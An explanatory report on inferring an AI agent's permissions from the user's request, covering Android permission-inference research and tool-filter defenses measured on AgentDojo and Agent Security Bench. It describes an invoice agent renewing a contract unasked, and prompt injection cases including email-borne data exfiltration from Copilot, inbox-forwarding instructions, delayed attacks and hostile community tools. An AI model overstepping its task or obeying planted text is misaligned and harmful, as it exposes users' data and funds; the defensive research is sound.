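# Deriving an AI agent's permissions from the user's request

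## What is a task-derived permission policy, and what problem does it address?

A task-derived permission policy is a set of rules, inferred from a user's request to an AI agent, that lists the actions the agent may take while carrying out that request. If the user asks for a summary of a contract, the rules might let the agent open the contract and do nothing else. Separate software checks every action against the rules and blocks any that they don't allow. The approach applies an old principle of computer security, that a program should have only the permissions its job needs, to software whose job changes with each request.

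### Agents and the permissions they hold

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function that another program runs, such as searching a mailbox, writing a file or making a payment. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives a value for each of its arguments. A call to `send_email`, for example, might give an address, a subject and a body. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the model then produces another call or a final answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for mentions of an event in recent email, summarized and saved to a text file. To carry out that one-sentence request, the model chooses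 to make a search, some retrievals and a write to local storage.

Developers usually connect an agent's tools before a user makes a request. An assistant that deletes newsletters on Monday may have to book a flight on Tuesday, so it has the tools for both on both days. Christodorescu and colleagues write that an agent typically has uniform access to all its tool calls, whether or not the current task needs them. They contrast this with Android, where an app does a fixed set of things, its developer picks permissions to match, and a reviewer can read the code to see why the app needs each one. An agent has no such code to read because it puts together a new program for every request.

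### How the spare permissions do harm

The better-known danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in text the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to language models having no formal way to tell instructions from data. The user's request and the contents of a web page reach the model as the same kind of text.

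Email is an especially easy way in for attackers because anyone can send it. Christodorescu and colleagues collected real attacks, including one on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. The attacker sent an email containing a hidden prompt. When the user asked Copilot for something ordinary, such as a summary, the prompt directed Copilot to find private data and encode it in a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. The attack relied on Copilot's permission to search the rest of the user's data, although the user had asked only for a summary.

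Most single prompt injection attempts fail. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, analysed the submissions to LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which people attacked a defended email assistant. To succeed, a message had to reach the model, get past the defenses, trigger a tool call and give that call the right address and content. Only 0.814% of 370,724 submissions succeeded in the first phase, and 0.337% of 90,916 in the second. That is still more than 3,000 successful attacks, and sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing.

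The second danger can arise without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, but renewal still commits the company to a contract, and nobody asked the agent to do that. An employee would probably have stopped to ask, and conventional software would have stopped because no rule covered the case.

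The invoice case is harder to prevent than the Copilot one. Summarizing does not require searching all the user's data, so one can remove that permission. Processing invoices does require the payment tool, so any rule that stops the renewal has to distinguish paying an approved invoice from entering into a new agreement, and both may look like the same call with a different payee.

### Least privilege, and who decides what "least" means

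The standard remedy in computer security is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job needs. It limits the consequences when the model is fooled or overreaches, but doesn't prevent either.

Companies that build and host agents now recommend limiting an agent's authority to its task. OpenAI's guide includes this among its core principles and warns that a connection to a tool is not permission to use everything the tool exposes. In the guide's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent can read the code repository, run company-approved tests and submit its fix as a draft, but it has no authority to put code into production. If text in the repository tells it to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test, the agent may waste time or propose a bad change, but it can do no further damage. In *The Agent Access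 Model*, Silverlock, of the network company Cloudflare, likewise says an agent should have only enough authority to complete its task, with credentials that expire when the task does. He also insists that the limits sit outside the model, because an instruction such as "never send data to third parties" influences the agent's behavior, but an attacker's text can counteract it.

A fixed permission policy is hard to write because the access an agent needs changes with each request. Suppose a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track bugs, saying that the work is done. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, least privilege here means that the agent may go to issue 745 and write in its comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent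 needs to read and has no reason to write. A fixed policy that serves both requests, and the next one about issue 746, has to allow reading and writing on every issue, which blocks very little. A fixed policy that allows only what the first request needs would block the others. An email assistant has the same problem. Its user will sometimes want it to send email, but a policy that permits sending in general also permits sending the whole inbox to a stranger.

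Silverlock proposes a template for each kind of task, which a person approves once and the system applies to every run. For example, a template might allow the nightly reconciliation job to read three specific tables and post to one channel. This seems clearly right for a job that repeats every night, and it needs no inference. But he acknowledges that somebody must decide what "least" means, and that those people tend to grant too much because it saves them support tickets.

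Templates work less well for a personal assistant, because its users make up new kinds of tasks all day and no one is on hand to write templates for them. Vendors' current advice leaves users to limit the assistant's permissions themselves, though they may have no security expertise. Christodorescu and colleagues cite OpenAI documentation that tells users to enable only the connectors the current task needs, and they describe this as manually enforced least privilege. The remaining option is to derive permissions from the request itself. They define the problem as securely predicting an agent's privilege, which changes with the task, from the task description. They consider this difficult because people leave a lot out of their requests, and the material that could fill the gaps is largely text an attacker may have written.

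### One request, one policy, three tool calls

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Summarize my unread email and post the summary to my Slack" (a workplace messaging service). The agent has tools to read, send and delete email and to post to Slack. In one of the unread messages, a stranger asks the reader to forward the entire inbox to an outside address.

Before the agent starts, a policy-writing model, separate from the agent, turns the request into rules. They might look like this:

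```
allow  read_email   if folder = "inbox" and status = "unread"
allow  post_slack   if channel = the user's own direct messages
deny   everything else
```

The enforcer compares each tool call with these rules. It is ordinary code, and it always returns the same result for the same call.

The agent first calls `read_email` with the folder set to the inbox and the status set to unread. The call matches the first rule, so the enforcer lets it run. The returned messages include the stranger's, so the agent's context now contains the attacker's instruction.

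Suppose the agent follows the stranger's instructions. Its second call is `send_email`, with the outside address as recipient and the contents of the inbox as the body. No rule allows `send_email`, so the enforcer blocks the call and returns a refusal to the agent. The wording of the stranger's message doesn't affect this decision, because the enforcer never reads the message.

The agent returns to its task and makes a third call, `post_slack`, with the user's own direct messages as the channel and the summary as the text. The second rule allows that channel, so the post goes through. If the planted line had asked for a post to a company-wide channel, the rule would have allowed the tool but blocked the call because of the channel. The rules don't restrict the text of the post, and it is hard to see how they could, since nobody knows the wording of a summary before the agent writes it. If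 the stranger's message has distorted the summary, the rules don't stop the agent from posting it.

The policy-writing model can get the rules wrong. If it had added a rule allowing `send_email` because summaries are often emailed, the policy would have been over-broad, meaning that it would allow calls the task does not need, and the forwarding attack could have worked. An over-narrow policy blocks calls the task does need. This policy would be over-narrow if the user meant a team channel by "my Slack", which is unclear from the request. Among existing systems, Conseca writes the rules before the agent starts, and Progent can also update them during the task.

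### What the method takes on trust

Any claim that such a policy stops attacks depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker can and cannot touch. The usual one trusts the user's request and distrusts everything the agent reads afterwards. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the user is benign and gives a legitimate task, and that the tools work correctly except that any of them may return poisoned data. Because no one can know in advance which ones will, a defense has to treat every tool output as potentially hostile. Untrusted content is text that someone other than the user may have written.

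This is why the policy-writing model in the example received the request but not the mailbox. If it had read the email first, to write better rules, the stranger's message could have led it to add a rule for `send_email`. The model's trusted context is the information it may read, on the assumption that no attacker can alter that information. Keeping this context small protects the policy but gives the model less to work from when the request is vague.

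Trusted and untrusted text are harder to separate in practice. A model that writes the policy needs descriptions of the available tools so it can name them in rules, and third parties write the descriptions of their own tools. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss attacks that hide misleading usage examples in these descriptions. A user who pastes a paragraph from a website into the request also adds an outsider's words to the trusted text, probably without noticing.

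### AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench

Researchers have tested most of these defenses on two collections of simulated tasks, and how those collections work affects what a good score means.

AgentDojo, built by Debenedetti and colleagues, simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and an online bank. Each setting has a stored state, such as an inbox or account balances, that the agent reads and changes with tools, 74 in all. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases, 240 of them from the office workspace's 40 tasks and 6 goals. Later versions have more; Bhagwatkar and colleagues count 949. The attacker's text appears where outside data naturally would, such as in an email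 body or a file. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that fixed functions check the final state to see whether an email went out or money moved. This avoids relying on a second model to judge the outcome, which a planted instruction could fool.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has ten scenarios, from investment to IT management, with one agent for each, 50 ordinary tasks, 20 ordinary tools and 400 attack tools. Its attacker is much stronger than AgentDojo's and can add tools to the agent's toolkit, edit the user's prompt, poison the agent's stored memory or plant instructions in the system prompt. Some of these attacks fall outside the usual threat model. If an attacker has rewritten the request, a policy derived from it will permit what the attacker wrote. Across thirteen models, edited prompts succeeded 72.68%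 of the time on average and instructions planted in tool outputs 27.55%, so it matters which attack a quoted ASB figure refers to.

ASB and AgentDojo also require different things from a permission policy. In ASB, an attack succeeds when the agent uses an attack tool, and no ordinary task needs one, so a correct list of tool names blocks every attack. AgentDojo contains no malicious tools, as *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) notes, and its attacks misuse the tools that benign tasks need. For example, an agent may call `send_money` either to pay a bill or to steal from the account, and only a rule about the arguments can distinguish the two calls.

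Neither collection is very demanding compared with real work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3 tools and one step per task in ASB, compared with 19.87 tools and 3.49 steps in AgentDojo. It also reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan based on what it reads. For the rest, the request alone is enough to predict the tool calls. For example, "Pay the bill" means reading a file and then sending money, even though the amount to send is in the file. Results on AgentDojo therefore probably overstate how well methods that fix permissions in advance would work on real tasks.

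Bhagwatkar and colleagues found faults in both AgentDojo and ASB. In some AgentDojo cases, the planted text overwrites data the task needs, such as the payment amounts in a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attacker. ASB's fault is more serious for the study of permissions. Its software adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent works with, whether or not the agent selected them. When the researchers let the agent choose freely from the full set, attack success fell from about 70% to 9.25%. A defense that removes unneeded tools will look very strong on the original ASB, partly because it removes tools that the benchmark itself inserted.

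### Three measures

This research repeatedly uses three percentages. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task despite the planted instruction. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal.

A hypothetical test could pair each of 10 user tasks with each of 4 attacker goals, giving 40 security cases, and run the agent with and without a policy.

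| Measure | No policy | With a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 8 of 10 tasks, 80% | 7 of 10 tasks, 70% |
| Utility under attack | 20 of 40 cases, 50% | 26 of 40 cases, 65% |
| Attack success rate | 12 of 40 cases, 30% | 1 of 40 cases, 2.5% |

The policy was too narrow for one task, which the agent could finish before and now cannot, but eleven attacks that used to work now fail. Although benign utility fell, utility under attack rose because the agent more often returns to the user's task once the enforcer has refused the attacker's call. Benign utility (the top row) matters most for a system that expects few attacks. A larger loss there might be acceptable for a system that reads the open web all day.

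Attack success rate means little by itself. A policy that denies everything scores 0%, and a weak model can also score low. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average attack success rate, 19.01%, but it completed none of the ordinary tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models are generally easier to attack, since a model has to be competent to carry out the attacker's instructions. Yet *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that attack success rate is the most common metric in the field and that only 19 of the papers using it also report utility under the same attack.

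Papers sometimes define the same metric differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case toward utility under attack only if the agent finishes the user's task with no adversarial side effects. Bhagwatkar and colleagues define it as the share of user tasks solved while injected text is present. They report a utility under attack of 50.01% and an attack success rate of 57.69% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on AgentDojo with no defense. The two add up to more than 100%, so in some runs the agent must have completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

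## How did mobile security research infer permissions from app descriptions?

In the early 2010s, security researchers tried to use the description a developer writes for the app store to work out which permissions an Android app should have.

### Permissions granted at installation

Android then used install-time permissions. A developer listed the permissions an app required, and the phone showed the list during installation. The user had to accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, counted 134 permissions in Android 2.2. Android classed some of them as "dangerous", such as those for sending text messages or reading the user's contacts.

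Felt and colleagues built a tool called Stowaway to find out whether developers requested only the permissions their apps needed. It finds every call that an app's code makes to the Android API, the set of functions that Android offers to apps, looks up the permissions those calls require, and compares them with the permissions the app requests. The official documentation gave permission requirements for only 78 functions, so the researchers tested the API themselves and found requirements for 1,259.

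In a study of 940 apps, about a third requested permissions their code did not use. Among the 795 apps that the Stowaway tool could analyse fully, 56% of those with unneeded permissions had only one, and 6% had more than four. Developer confusion explains much of the excess. An app that opens the phone's own camera app to take a picture doesn't need the camera permission, yet 81% of the apps that requested this permission unnecessarily were doing that. Developers also had a reason to request permissions before they needed them, because an update that added permissions would not install automatically. Since developers got the list wrong about a third of the time for code they had written themselves, one should not expect perfection from a system that has only a paragraph of text.

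Stowaway can't determine whether a user would want a particular use of a permission. Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014) point out in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* that WhatsApp sent all of the user's contacts to a server when first started. The code uses the contacts permission, so Stowaway would not flag it. Most people would accept this from a messaging app but object to it from a wallpaper app. To distinguish the two cases, a system needs information about what the app is for, and the store description was the obvious source.

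### WHYPER: matching sentences to documentation

*WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) was the first system to look in an app's description for a reason the app needs each permission. It checks one permission at a time, in four steps.

1. It splits the description into sentences. This is harder than it sounds, because developers write bulleted lists and scatter full stops through abbreviations. Names such as "Google Maps" become single units so that the parser doesn't take them apart.
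2. A standard grammar parser works out how the words in each sentence relate, and WHYPER turns the result into a tree that links actions to the things they act on.
3. For each permission, WHYPER has a small model built from Android's API documentation. The model for reading contacts lists the things the permission covers, such as email addresses, phone numbers and birthdays, together with the actions an app can perform on them.
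4. WHYPER searches each sentence's tree for one of those things joined to one of its actions. If no sentence in the description matches, it notifies the user that the developer has given no reason for the permission.

One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Also you can share the yoga exercise to your friends via Email and SMS". WHYPER doesn't find the word "contact" in it, so it looks for the things the contacts model lists under "contact". It finds "email", moves up the tree to the verb "share", and matches that to "send", an action the model allows on email. WHYPER therefore counts the sentence as a reason to read contacts.

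Pandita and colleagues tested WHYPER on 581 popular apps that requested access to contacts, the calendar or the microphone. Three of the researchers read the 9,953 sentences in the descriptions and marked 763 as describing a need for one of the permissions. WHYPER picked out 751 sentences, of which 622 were correct. That gives a precision (the share of its picks that were correct) of 82.8% and a recall (the share of the 763 that it found) of 81.5%. A plain keyword search had almost the same recall, but its precision was about 40 percentage points lower. For contacts, the keyword search produced 265 false matches, compared with WHYPER's 18. Many of the 265 presumably came from lines like "contact me if there is a bad translation".

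WHYPER wrongly accepted "You can now turn recordings into ringtones" as a reason to record audio, because "turn" scored 93.3% similar to "start" in its dictionary, and starting a recording does need the microphone. It also missed "Blow into the mic to extinguish the flame like a real candle", because the API documentation doesn't connect blowing with recording. Pandita and colleagues consider the false match worse, since it can mislead users into thinking a description justifies a permission.

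### AutoCog: learning from what other apps request

API documentation provides a limited vocabulary for matching app descriptions to permissions. A banking app needs the camera so that customers can deposit checks by photographing them, but camera documentation would not connect "deposit" and "check" with the camera. *AutoCog* (Qu, Rastogi and colleagues, 2014) instead learned such connections from the descriptions and requested permissions of 37,845 apps.

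AutoCog first groups noun phrases with similar meanings, such as "map" and "interactive map", using a measure of relatedness based on Wikipedia. It then scores how strongly each phrase goes with each permission. The published formula combines two ratios, weighted by how closely the phrases in a group are related. With the weights set aside, the two ratios are equal, and the score reduces to

score = P(permission | phrase) / P(permission) − 1

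where P(permission) is the share of all apps that request the permission and P(permission | phrase) is the share among apps whose descriptions contain the phrase. About 17% of the apps requested the camera. If 68% of the apps with "barcode" in their descriptions did so, "barcode" would score 68/17 − 1 = 3. A score of zero would mean the phrase carried no information about the permission.

AutoCog keeps the 500 best phrases for each permission. Because a phrase alone can be misleading, as when a developer mentions "another app like Google Maps" in passing, AutoCog pairs each phrase with a word that governs it, such as "barcode" with "scan". It keeps a pair only if enough app descriptions contain it and at least 80% of those apps (more for some permissions) request the permission. A new description supports a permission if one of its sentences contains a pair close enough in meaning to a stored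 pair.

AutoCog reached an average precision of 92.6% and recall of 92.0% on eleven permissions. WHYPER reached 85.5% and 66.5% on the ten of them it could handle. AutoCog found the candle sentence, but it accepted "Set recordings as ringtone" as a reason to record audio, nearly the same mistake WHYPER had made. Apps with "recordings" in their descriptions often request the microphone, and this correlation is AutoCog's only evidence.

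Any method that learns from developers' requests has this weakness. Felt and colleagues had found that about a third of apps request permissions they don't need, and AutoCog treats every request in its training data as a sign of need. If most apps of some kind make the same unnecessary request, AutoCog will learn to count it as justified. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that if many antivirus apps request permission to see which other apps are running, the word "antivirus" becomes linked to that permission even if the two are unrelated.

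### CHABADA: looking for the odd one out

CHABADA, a system by Gorla and colleagues, assumes that apps with similar descriptions should behave similarly, and looks for apps that don't. It doesn't try to connect particular sentences with particular permissions. The researchers started with 22,521 free apps from Google's store. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, sorted the vocabulary of the descriptions into 30 topics such as weather, music and travel. A clustering algorithm then put the apps into 32 groups according to their mix of topics.

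Within each group, CHABADA records which sensitive API functions each app's code can call, trains a classifier on what is usual, and ranks the apps by their distance from that norm. For example, it flagged a London restaurant guide in the "navigation and travel" group, where using the phone's location is normal. The guide also collected the phone's device identifier, the user's phone number and the list of accounts on the device, and sent them to an advertising service that the description did not mention.

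One of the researchers examined the five most unusual apps in each group, 160 in total, and judged 26% of them malicious, 13% dubious and 61% benign. In a separate test with 172 known malicious apps, CHABADA flagged 56% of them, along with 16% of ordinary apps, although it had not been trained on any malware. Without the grouping by topic it caught only 24% of the malicious apps, so the descriptions clearly helped. A year later, *Mining Android Apps for Anomalous Behaviors* (Gorla, 2015) reported detecting over 70% of novel malware.

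CHABADA detects uncommon behavior, which is not necessarily wrong. Because many apps in the "money" group contained advertising code that collected personal data, CHABADA flagged two poker games for *not* collecting any. It also flagged the music service SoundCloud for recording audio, which its developers had described openly but few other apps in its group did.

### The gap between the description and the need

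All three systems depend on developers describing what their apps do, which developers often fail to do. For most permissions, Qu and colleagues had three people read the descriptions of 150 apps that requested the permission and decide whether any sentence implied it. For contacts, calendar and microphone, they reused Pandita and colleagues' published labels, which cover around 200 apps per permission.

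| Permission | Share of all apps requesting it | Share of sampled descriptions that implied it |
|---|---|---|
| Record audio | 11.1% | 64.0% |
| Read contacts | 13.7% | 56.8% |
| Use the camera | 17.3% | 48.7% |
| Write to external storage | 80.3% | 38.7% |
| List the user's accounts | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| Read the call log | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| See running apps | 16.4% | 2.0% |

Readers were best at inferring permissions for things users can see and name. Storage is the most requested permission in the table, but developers have little reason to mention it because saving a file is a routine part of other features. Pandita and colleagues expected their method to fail on internet access because nearly every app uses it, so developers have little reason to mention it either.

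Qu and colleagues left the last two permissions in the table, and the permission to make phone calls, out of AutoCog's test because so few descriptions implied them. For the rest, they measured how well AutoCog agreed with people reading the same descriptions. Its precision of 92.6% therefore shows that it interprets descriptions much as people do, but not that it can identify the permissions an app needs. When they ran it on another 45,811 apps, only 9.1% had descriptions that accounted for all the studied permissions the app requested.

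Developers also write descriptions to attract downloads. The restaurant guide's description ends with a list of search terms, from "bars" to "supper". Pandita and colleagues designed WHYPER so that a list of keywords alone wouldn't count as a reason for a permission, but they didn't try to catch developers who lie in full sentences. They hoped that users would notice a false claim or that the store would remove the app for it.

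Even an honest and complete description covers the app as a whole, while users are often concerned with what it does at a particular moment. A voice-recorder app needs the microphone, but Pandita and colleagues concede that it could use the same permission to eavesdrop. The description can't show whether the user started a given recording or the app started it at night.

### From descriptions to context

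Later research therefore looked at the circumstances of each access. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) wanted future systems to recognise when users would want to decide for themselves. They modified Android to record when apps used protected resources, gave phones running this version to 36 people and collected 27 million data points. In interviews afterwards, at least 80% of the participants said they would have blocked at least one of the requests. Their preferences depended partly on whether they could see the app on the screen at the time.

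Asking the user about every access is not a solution because, as Wijesekera and colleagues warn, people who are asked too often may come to approve everything. Wijesekera and others later proposed that a machine-learning model make most of these decisions by predicting what the user would choose in that context, and a later field study tested this on people's own phones. The equivalent for agents learns from a user's earlier decisions about tool calls. Liu, He and colleagues also matched text to behavior in *Correlating UI Contexts with Sensitive API Calls*, but their tool, APICOG, judges a sensitive call by what is on the app's screen when the call happens, not by the app's description.

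### What carries over to an agent's user

A request to an agent is in some ways a better source for inferring permissions than an app description. The user writes it, rather than the party that wants the permissions. It also concerns one task. A project-tracking app's description might justify write access to every issue for as long as the app is installed, while a request to comment on issue 745 justifies one comment on that issue.

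Requests are usually much shorter than app descriptions, though. The descriptions in Pandita and colleagues' test averaged 17 sentences, while a request may be only one. Like developers writing descriptions, users also leave out routine steps. "Invite Dana to lunch on Friday" may require looking up Dana's address and checking the calendar. A current language model would probably have no trouble with the candle sentence, or with guessing that an invitation needs an address. But a request may omit details that the model can't infer from the text, such as which of two Danas to invite.

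Errors also have different consequences. WHYPER and AutoCog checked each permission on the developer's list against the text, so a mistake led to an unnecessary warning or a missing one. A policy-writing model must produce the list itself, and the enforcer then applies it, so overlooking a needed permission can stop the task. If the model identified each needed permission 92% of the time, which was AutoCog's recall, and its misses were independent, it would identify all the permissions for a four-permission task only about 72% of the time.

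The Android results also don't show whether a system can infer permissions as narrow as an agent's task requires. Permission to read contacts covered the whole address book, and none of the three systems had to choose a recipient, a folder or an amount of money. In the inbox-summary example, the most important rule restricts posting to a particular Slack channel, and none of this work includes an equivalent.

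Agent researchers have one advantage in evaluation, which is that they can run a task under the inferred policy and see whether it finishes. Pandita, Qu and their colleagues could only compare their systems' results with people's readings of the same app descriptions.

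## How far does it help to give the agent only the tools its task needs?

The simplest way to fit an agent's permissions to a request is to limit which tools the agent has. With a tool filter, a model picks the tools the task needs, and the surrounding software removes the rest before the agent starts. The filter ignores the arguments passed to those tools, so it can't restrict an agent to one recipient or one folder. But it needs only one extra model call, so a more elaborate policy is worth using only if it works better.

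### How the filter works

Debenedetti and colleagues included a tool filter among the defenses they tested on AgentDojo. It has three steps.

1. The software gives the model the user's request and the list of tools, and instructs it to output the names of the tools that are relevant to the task.
2. The software keeps those tools and removes the others.
3. The agent starts work with the shortened list, and only now reads any email, file or web page.

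For the earlier request, "Summarize my unread email and post the summary to my Slack", the model should name `read_email` and `post_slack`, so the agent loses the tools for sending and deleting email. The agent may well still decide to forward the inbox as the stranger's message asks, but it can't send email. A planted instruction to post the inbox to a company-wide Slack channel would still work, because `post_slack` accepts any channel. The filter also doesn't limit the agent to unread messages.

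An attacker would find it very hard to undo the filter's choice, because the model makes it before any of the attacker's text arrives. The software then removes the other tools, and no later text can restore them. Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a defense that repeats the user's request after every tool call, but they point out that an attacker could simply tell the agent to ignore later instructions.

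The AgentDojo paper identifies a way around the filter that its benchmark doesn't test. If a user gives an agent several tasks in one conversation, a planted instruction read during the first task could tell the agent to wait until a later task brings the tool the attacker needs. When the user asks the agent to email Dana, `send_email` becomes available while the old instruction is still in the agent's context. Clearing the context between tasks would prevent this, but the agent would also forget what the user said earlier.

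The early choice is also the filter's main weakness, because the model has to guess the whole plan from the request. It cannot tell from "Do what Dana asks in her latest email" which tools the agent will need. If it keeps only `read_email`, the agent cannot do anything Dana asks, and if it keeps every tool, the filter gives no protection. Requests also leave out routine steps, which causes a milder form of the problem. If the filter drops a tool for looking up addresses, the agent cannot get it back during the task.

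### What it achieved on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, from either 47.7% or 57.7% depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. Utility under attack rose from 50.0% to 56.3%. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that in many of the test cases the user's task requires only reading, while the attacker's goal requires writing or sending something.

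In 17% of the cases, the tools the task needs are also enough for the attack, so even a perfect filter would leave those attacks possible. If they succeeded about as often as attacks in general, the overall success rate would be 8% to 10% (17% of 47.7% or of 57.7%), close to the measured 7.5%. The filter was therefore probably already blocking nearly everything that selecting tools by name can block, so a better model in the same role would add little security, though it might cause fewer tasks to fail.

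### The 2025 rerun, suite by suite

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, reran the filter on a slightly later version of GPT-4o and reported results separately for each of AgentDojo's four task suites. Each cell below gives the figure for the undefended agent, then the figure for the agent with the filter.

| Suite | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
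|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 77.5% → 65.0% | 38.3% → 59.2% | 26.7% → 2.9% |
| Slack | 95.2% → 76.2% | 62.9% → 49.5% | 74.3% → 6.7% |
| Travel | 75.0% → 75.0% | 55.7% → 66.4% | 27.1% → 10.7% |
| Banking | 87.5% → 68.8% | 78.5% → 65.3% | 49.3% → 15.3% |

When the results are converted into counts, successful attacks fell from 251 to 51 of 629, or from 40% to 8%, which agrees well with the original result. The agent completed 68 of 97 ordinary tasks, down from 80.

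The filter did best on security in the workspace suite, which has 24 tools for email, calendar and files. Many of the suite's tasks are questions, such as how many appointments the user has on a given day. Attackers typically want the agent to send an email, for instance one containing a security code. The agent can answer such questions without the sending tool, so the filter can remove it. Utility under attack rose by 21 points.

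More attacks remained possible in the banking suite than in any other. Its attackers mostly want to move money, and the agent also needs the payment tool when a user asks it to pay a bill. The suite has only 11 tools, so there are also fewer to remove.

Slack also has 11 tools, yet the filter stopped 71 of the 78 attacks that had succeeded there. These attacks plant text in web pages to make the agent, for example, send a colleague a phishing link, and apparently few of the users' own tasks need the tool the attack uses. But utility under attack fell in both Slack and banking. The undefended agent had often completed the user's task as well as the attacker's, so blocking attacks saved few user tasks, and the filter made some fail by removing a tool they needed.

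The filter did not reduce benign utility in the travel suite, which has the most tools (28). Requests to find or book a hotel probably make the necessary tools easy to predict. Some of the remaining attacks may have needed no tool. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which tests a different defense on the same suites, attributes part of its remaining attack success on travel to a goal that the agent fulfils just by what it tells the user.

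### How many tasks the filter really costs

Zhang and colleagues blame the lost tasks on the filter removing whole tools when it could have blocked only their harmful uses, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the same experiment, they tested delimiting, a defense that marks off the text the agent should obey and removes no tools. Benign utility on the workspace suite fell to 65.0% under both defenses. Some of the loss on that suite could come from variation between runs, since each suite has 16 to 40 tasks and a single task accounts for 2.5 to 6.3 percentage points.

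The losses in banking and Slack look more real. The filter lost three banking tasks and four Slack tasks, while delimiting lost no banking tasks and one Slack task.

By contrast, Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, re-scored AgentDojo's built-in defenses and found that attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time with the tool filter, with no loss of benign utility. An allowlist written by a language model did nearly as well. The measured loss of benign utility across all suites therefore ranges from zero to about 12 points, while the evidence that the filter stops most of these attacks is much more consistent.

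Less is known about how much the filter helps current models, which may no longer fall for AgentDojo's attacks. In Shavit's live pilot with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without a defense. On such a model the filter can't lower the attack success rate, and it could still remove a tool the task needs. But the filter can help if an attacker finds a better prompt, because the tool the attack needs would still be missing. A benchmark with one fixed attack can't measure that benefit on such a model.

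### A policy with more than a list of tools

Zhang and colleagues ran the filter mainly as a comparison for their own design, AgentSandbox. AgentSandbox keeps a long-lived agent that knows the user's personal details away from the outside world, and creates a temporary agent for each task. A component between the two, the Data Minimizer, decides how much of the user's data the temporary agent receives. It also prompts a language model to list the allowed and restricted tools for the task, set limits on their parameters and rate the risk of the request. Other components check what goes out to external services and what comes back.

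Attacks succeeded in 24 of 629 cases with AgentSandbox and 51 with the filter. The agent completed 77 of the 97 ordinary tasks with AgentSandbox and 68 with the filter. In banking, where the filter did worst, 5.6% of attacks succeeded against AgentSandbox, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as it did with no defense. These results fit the idea that limiting a tool's parameters helps when the user and the attacker need the same tool.

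It is weak evidence for that idea, though, because the paper tests all the components together, and the improvement could have come from any of them. AgentSandbox also improves its own prompts by trying versions and keeping those with the best task outcomes, and the paper doesn't describe a separate set of tasks for this tuning. In its worked example of a blocked attack, a tool filter would have been enough without parameter limits. A user asks for total spending in March 2022, a transaction note contains an instruction to send money, and the system refuses because the policy doesn't permit `send_money`.

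### When one of the tools is hostile

In the attacks described so far, the attacker controlled text but not the tools. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui et al., 2025) studies agents whose developers have installed a malicious tool, which can easily happen when tools come from community repositories. The malicious tool is presented as a helper for a popular one, for example as a way to prepare its input, so that the agent calls both. It can then copy or alter the data passing between them. An automated version of this attack worked against 50 of 66 real tools tested from the repositories of LangChain and Llama-Index, two frameworks for building agents.

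The researchers then repeated the attacks for ten of the vulnerable tools, testing four defenses that included a tool filter with AgentDojo's prompt. They judged the filter the most effective and reported that it removed a large portion of the hostile tools. But it also removed some legitimate ones. When a user asked for stock prices, the filter removed both the hostile tool and the search engine the agent needed to find the prices, probably because the model didn't think a search engine was necessary.

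Their measurements look less favorable than this description. The agent called the hostile tool before its target in 67.4% of runs with the filter, compared with 77.8% without. When the hostile tool was meant to run after the target, the rates were 56.5% and 73.3%. Ten tools with five attempts each should give multiples of 2%, so these rates must come from a different number of runs. If that number excludes runs in which the filter had also removed the legitimate tool, the results would understate how many hostile tools the filter caught.

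They also found that a tool's description could influence the filter's choice enough to bring attack success back to about the level without a filter. The filtering model has little else to go on, because it sees what the developer has written about a tool but not what the code does. A filter can easily spot the attack tools in Agent Security Bench, but these hostile tools are described as useful for exactly the task at hand.

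Whether this matters depends on who writes the tool descriptions. Shavit's threat model treats the tool catalogue as trusted, which is reasonable for a company that writes or reviews its own tools, but not for a user who connects any tool they find in a public repository.

### Large catalogues

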